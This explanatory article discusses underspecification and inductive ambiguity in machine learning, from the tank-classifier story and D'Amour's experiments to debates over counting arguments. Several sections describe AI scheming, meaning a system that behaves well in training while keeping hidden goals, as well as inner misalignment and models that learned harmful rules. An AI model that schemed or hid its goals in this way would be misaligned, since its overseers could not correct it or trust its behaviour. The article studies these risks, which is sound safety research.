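| KWIK learning | A small or simple set that contains the true rule | None | At most *k* − 1 for *k* rules without noise | With high probability, every answer is right, whatever the inputs |
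| DivDis, D-BAT and ACE | Neural networks | Needed, including conflicting cases | A few labels to choose a model, then none | None for the chosen network |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any class with a limited VC dimension that contains the true rule | The test examples themselves | None, but it may refuse many inputs | Few errors on the test examples and few refusals on familiar inputs |
| Ginsberg and colleagues | Neural networks | A batch, sometimes of ten | None, one warning for the batch | A statistical test, with no limit on errors |
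| Cohen and colleagues | A list of policies that contains the demonstrator's | None in advance | Rarer over time | Events unlikely under the demonstrator stay limited in probability |

The guarantees of correct or safe behaviour all assume that the true rule is among those considered. The methods built for neural networks don't require stating a small set of rules, but they don't guarantee that training will find the intended one. Goldwasser's method allows much larger sets of rules than KWIK learning because it looks at the test examples first and ignores rival rules that differ on very few of them. In exchange, it tolerates a small share of errors, which Taylor and colleagues would not accept where one mistake is catastrophic.

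The numbers of questions the two methods ask are also not directly comparable, because a refusal protects Goldwasser's classifier from a possible error on one input without updating it. If a test set contained 1,000 tank pictures split evenly among the four combinations, the classifier would refuse about 500 of them, and a person would have to label each one. A KWIK learner would need one label. A developer could combine the two methods by having a person label one refused picture, adding it to the training data and running the search again. In this example, that would rule out the brightness rule and remove every refusal. With a neural network, the next search might find another rival that fits all the labels so far, and nobody knows how many rounds it would take to rule them all out.

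## Arguments over what the findings prove

Researchers who accept the same experimental results disagree about what follows from them. Some think the results show that good behaviour in training does not determine behaviour elsewhere, as MIRI had warned. Others reply that knowing how many rules fit a dataset helps very little in predicting which one training will find. Another objection is that these are all cases of distribution shift, which statisticians knew about long before MIRI wrote about it.

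### Good behaviour in training

Soon after D'Amour's study appeared, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah linked it to AI safety in his Alignment Newsletter. Inner alignment is the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers trained it on or a different one that produced the same behaviour in training. Shah sees concerns about inner alignment as mainly concerns about underspecification, and he describes the choice among models that fit the training data as effectively arbitrary.

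He was less impressed by the evidence. He did not find the problem particularly novel and called the neural-network experiments "not that compelling". The largest spread he mentions, 2.4 percentage points on one kind of corrupted image, seemed small to him given how much the images had changed. This criticism is fair for image classifiers, since corruption reduced their accuracy far more than the choice of seed did. It is less fair for the language results, where the seed strongly affected BERT's reliance on gender and on word overlap.

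These classifiers don't pursue goals, so applying D'Amour's experiments to inner alignment relies on an analogy between a labelling rule and a goal. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are closer to what Shah had in mind, though their goals were very simple and the researchers had deliberately created the ambiguity.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue against building superintelligent AI. According to the book's online resources, as quoted in a comment under the 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an AI would steer towards something it was not trained for "because there are many ways to perform well in training."

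An illustration from discussions of the book makes the same point with shapes. A few line segments represent the tests in training, and several very different outlines fit them equally well. The illustration represents a near-optimal set well, but it doesn't show that some outlines could be more likely than others, and critics of the argument focus on this omission.

### Counting rules

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope wrote a 2024 essay against an argument for expecting AIs to scheme, that is, to behave well in training only so that they can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith had argued in a report that a schemer could have almost any goal, while an honest system needs fairly specific goals to score well in training. On this argument, more of the possible high-scoring systems are schemers, so we should expect training to produce one, other things being equal.

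Belrose and Pope answer with a parody of the same form. In the parody, networks that generalise must compute fairly specific functions, while networks that only memorise may do anything on new inputs. There are more ways to memorise, so training should produce networks that memorise.

Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 10,000² = 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. Let *N* be the number of problems outside the training set. If we filled in the answers to those problems at random, the probability of getting at least half of them right would be below

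2^*N* × (1/19,999)^(*N*/2) = (4/19,999)^(*N*/2)

The first factor accounts for the ways to choose which problems to get right, of which there are at most 2^*N*. The result is less than one in 10 to the power of 184 million, yet the trained networks generalise to new problems.

The networks could have represented a solution that fits the training data but generalizes badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. These networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training from nearby parameter settings reached 98.5%, so training evidently does not pick at random from the functions that fit the training set.

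Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should get equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it assigns depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide what the tank classifier might learn into the type of tank and everything else, the principle gives type a probability of one half. If we divide it into type, brightness, shadow and time of day, type gets one quarter.

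*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point with a problem known as Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then draw a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means:

- If we pick the two endpoints at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
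- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it, the probability is 1/2.
- If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

The probability that a random chord of a circle exceeds a given length depends on how the chord is drawn. Similarly, a count of possible goals or rules means little without a description of how training selects one.

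The post's author still thinks that counting provides some evidence, though less the further the count is from how developers actually train systems. In the discussion, one critic argued that almost any reasonable way of distributing probability over an AI's possible goals gives friendly goals a tiny share. The author replied that, of all DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny share would produce one with legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. This example shows that a selection process can make a rare property common, but not that training selects for the intended rule.

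### What the parody leaves out

The memorising networks in the parody fail an in-distribution test, which uses held-out examples from the same source, but the brightness rule in the tank story passes it. In Geirhos and colleagues' four-level scheme, the parody concerns rules that fit only the training set, while inductive ambiguity concerns rules that also pass this test. Evidence that training avoids the first kind of rule doesn't show which rule of the second kind it will produce.

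As evidence about changed conditions, Belrose and Pope cite the finding by Miller and colleagues that accuracy on the original data predicts accuracy on shifted data very well. But that relationship was weak on the tissue slides, and later studies found that it could reverse when an accidental cue became misleading. Belrose and Pope also write that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want", since it would otherwise have no economic value. Commercial success shows that networks work in the conditions where people mostly use them. The melanoma classifier had European approval but still gave false alarms because of surgical ink.

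Another reply is that researchers spent years finding networks and training methods that generalise. Their success shows that memorisation could be overcome, but not that training would have avoided it at the first attempt. This is less reassuring about a new kind of ambiguity if developers will not get several attempts to resolve it.

### Simplicity as a way of counting

One reply below the essay argues that counting arguments and simplicity arguments amount to the same thing if we count parameter settings instead of functions. If a network has *n* yes-or-no parameters and a rule needs *m* of them to take particular values, the other *n* − *m* are free, so 2^(*n* − *m*) settings compute that rule. If a rule based on brightness needs 10 parameters and one based on the type of tank needs 30, then 2²⁰ times as many settings, or about a million, compute the brightness rule.

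This count makes the right prediction about addition. A table of 100 million arbitrary answers needs an enormous number of fixed parameters, while a procedure for adding needs few, so the networks that add greatly outnumber those that memorise. The same count predicts that a network will learn to classify tanks by brightness rather than by type. The parody therefore refutes the crude count of functions but not the corrected count, which favours the intended rule only when that rule is simpler.

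Singular learning theory turns this idea into a formula. AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast episode, describes it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep neural networks. Give each rule an average loss per example *L* and a learning coefficient λ, which is smaller for simpler rules. After *n* examples, the rule's probability is roughly proportional to

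e^(−*nL*) / *n*^λ

If two rules have the same loss after *n* examples, the simpler one is *n*^(λ₂ − λ₁) times as probable, where λ₁ is the simpler rule's coefficient and λ₂ is the more complex rule's. If the coefficients differ by 1, the simpler rule is 1,000 times as probable after 1,000 examples and a million times as probable after a million. More of the same ambiguous data therefore strengthens the preference for the simpler rule.

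Evidence against the simple rule eventually overcomes this preference. If the simple rule's loss is higher by 0.001 per example, it remains more probable for about the first 9,000 examples, after which the more accurate rule becomes more probable. A few levels with the coin elsewhere had a comparable effect on the CoinRun agents. But gradient descent does not draw rules in proportion to these probabilities, so the formula is only a guide to which rule it will produce.

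*You Are What You Eat* (2025) applies the theory to attempts to align powerful AI with human values by choosing its training data. Human values are complex, and the paper argues that many datasets may lead to "simplistic and dangerous alternative solutions". This expresses MIRI's worry more precisely than the shape picture does, because it predicts which wrong rule to expect. In Soares and Fallenstein's animatronic-figures example, too, the simplest generalisation was the harmful one.

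Defenders of deep learning can point to cases where the bias helps. Another comment below the essay observes that language models follow instructions in many languages although developers trained them mainly on English instructions. The training data fitted both a narrow rule, "follow English instructions", and a broad one, "follow instructions", and the models learned the broad one, as the developers wanted. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also learned a broad rule, but a harmful one. If the same preference for broad rules explains both cases, whether it helps depends on whether the broad rule is the intended one.

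The same commenter uses CoinRun to argue against the claim that training can't instil a chosen goal. When the coin was placed elsewhere in a few training levels, the agents mostly learned to seek it, even though astronomically many strange goals still fitted the training data. This is good evidence that training responds sensibly to informative examples, at least when the developer knows which examples are informative.

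### Frogs and flies

Belrose and Pope raise a more fundamental objection about whether there is a fact about which goal a system has learned. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what a frog is trying to catch when it snaps at a fly. In the frog's natural surroundings, small black dots are usually flies, so snapping at either gets it the same food. Natural selection can't favour "catch flies" over "catch black dots", and Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of evolution.

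Belrose and Pope think Fodor was wrong to assume that the frog has one precise inner goal. On their view, which they call goal reductionism, a goal is a description of a pattern of behaviour. Evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in all the situations they are likely to meet, and such a system has the right goal in every sense that matters in practice.

The rules "snap at flies" and "snap at small dark moving objects" give different answers when someone moves a lead pellet in front of a frog. An observer can describe that difference without claiming anything about what the frog wants, so the ambiguity remains. Belrose and Pope's standard covers only likely situations, which excludes the cases that concerned MIRI, where conditions change after training or the system's own actions change them. The two tank rules also raise no question about inner goals, because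 both are fully specified functions that label an American tank in sunshine differently.

Scheming would make the ambiguity far worse. A commenter on the essay points out that a system that understood its situation and wanted to keep its goal would give the right answers in training whatever that goal was, so no number of ordinary training examples could show which goal it had. The commenter thinks this does not describe the CoinRun agents and may not describe current language models well either. They add that if other reasons rule out scheming, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of catastrophe.

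### An old problem

Taylor and colleagues at MIRI claimed little novelty for the problem. They said their framing differed only slightly from the one by Amodei and others, mainly because Amodei's list of problems treated scalable oversight, the supervision of systems when human feedback is expensive, as a separate topic. They also credited a long line of statistical work. A Bayesian classifier, which keeps a probability for each setting of its parameters, would automatically become uncertain about an American tank in sunshine if one parameter recorded how much brightness mattered, but the difficulty is in having the right parameters to begin with.

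They traced the idea of asking about cases on which hypotheses disagree to the field of active learning, including a 1992 paper by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky. The most relevant measure they cite is Steve Hanneke's disagreement coefficient (2007), which works as follows:

1. Define the distance between two rules as the probability that they disagree on an example from the training source.
2. Collect all the rules within a distance *r* of the true one.
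3. Find the probability that an example from the source falls where at least two of these rules disagree.
4. Divide that probability by *r*. The largest value this ratio takes as *r* varies is the coefficient.

When inputs are spread evenly along a line and each rule is "yes" above a threshold, the rules within a distance *r* of the true rule have thresholds up to *r* on either side of the true threshold. They disagree on a stretch of probability 2*r*, so the coefficient is 2. When the coefficient is low, the region of doubt shrinks quickly as the learner gets closer to the truth, so the learner needs few labels.

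In the original tank photographs, however, the distance between the type rule and the brightness rule is zero, because they agree on everything the source produces. An American tank in sunshine has probability zero there, so it doesn't count as a disagreement. Under a standard theory of when to ask questions, the tank data would therefore be settled. Statisticians had supplied the idea of querying disagreements, but much of the theory defined disagreement in a way that excluded this kind of ambiguity. KWIK learning, which also came from outside MIRI, did not exclude it.

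A separate question is whether underspecification is just distribution shift. D'Amour and Heller distinguish it from better-known causes of failure, such as badly curated data or a training task that doesn't match the application. They say behaviour can still vary between training runs after developers deal with those causes. Distribution shift is a change in the inputs, while underspecification is a property of the training procedure that exists before any such change. Older ideas about shift and confounding explain the pneumonia results well, but they don't explain why two retinal models with matching calibration on familiar cameras behaved differently on a new one.

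The abstract of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* uses the word "ambiguity" for underspecification. The shared word is weak evidence that either D'Amour's group or MIRI drew on the other, since Breiman had named the multiplicity of good models in 2001 and the tank story was in print by 1992. This history also limits how much credit MIRI can take from the experiments. A confirmed prediction favours one school over another only if the other would have denied it, and few statisticians would have denied that several models can fit the same data. MIRI's more distinctive demand was for a learner that notices the ambiguity, asks about it and makes almost no serious mistakes, and D'Amour's experiments do not test any such learner.

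### Arbitrary choices and predictable ones

Results seem to conflict on whether a model's choice among rules that fit the training data is arbitrary or predictable. Some BERT models relied on word overlap far more than others when only the random seed differed, which suggests the choice is arbitrary. But when Teney and colleagues trained 32 ordinary models on collages in which any of the four pictures was enough to predict the label, all 32 used the digit.

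One simple model can produce both underspecification and shortcut learning. Suppose the training pipeline favours an easy rule over the intended one by a fixed margin, and each seed adds a random push, drawn from a bell curve, toward one rule or the other. A run learns the intended rule only if its push toward that rule exceeds the margin. The table gives the margin in standard deviations of the push.

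| Margin | Runs that learn the easy rule | Chance that 32 runs all learn it | Pairs of runs that learn different rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Almost 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 0.4% | 27% |
| 2 | 98% | 48% | 4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 96% | 0.3% |

The collages would be near the bottom of the table, since a handwritten digit is much easier to classify than a vehicle. The HANS sentences with subject and object swapped would be nearer the top, perhaps because BERT had already learned enough grammar in pretraining to compete with word overlap. The passive sentences, on which all 100 models failed, would be near the bottom. The same set of models can therefore look arbitrary on one kind of input and predictable on another. The model behind the table is crude, because BERT's reliance on the shortcut varied by degrees, and the two experiments also differ in task, network and the strength of the correlation.

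This makes it unsafe to treat either pattern as typical. The top of the table fits Shah's description of an effectively arbitrary choice, as well as the suggestion in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that training a powerful AI twice might give it different preferences each time. Critics of the shape picture expect training to be more consistent than that, and the collages support them. But consistency is reassuring only if training consistently finds the intended rule, and in the collages it learned to use the digit whichever image the developer might have meant.

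Predictability helps developers who check for easy cues before training, as Hermann and Lampinen did. But someone must first name the features and label examples of each, and a developer who had never thought of brightness would not test for it.

The third of the four claims is that the learner can notice the ambiguity and ask. A learner that compares retrained copies of itself relies on the copies disagreeing. The last column of the table shows that this happens less often as the preference for the easy rule grows. With no margin, half of all pairs of copies would learn different rules and so disagree on the inputs where those rules differ. With a margin of three standard deviations, only about one pair in 370 would. Nearly all pairs would then agree on the wrong answer, so the learner would have no reason to ask. A wrong choice that a researcher could predict is therefore harder for this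 kind of learner to detect than an arbitrary one.

Diverse-hypothesis training can find rules that 32 seeds miss because it tries to overcome the margin by penalising agreement between hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues suggested that a system might instead detect ambiguity without comparing separate hypotheses. It would keep one joint probability distribution over the answers to every possible question, so its uncertainty about an American tank in sunshine would appear directly in its answer. They thought useful guarantees might follow if this distribution gave some weight to a good distribution. However, a full joint distribution would be far too large to compute with, and an approximation trained by the usual methods could have the same preference for the easy rule.
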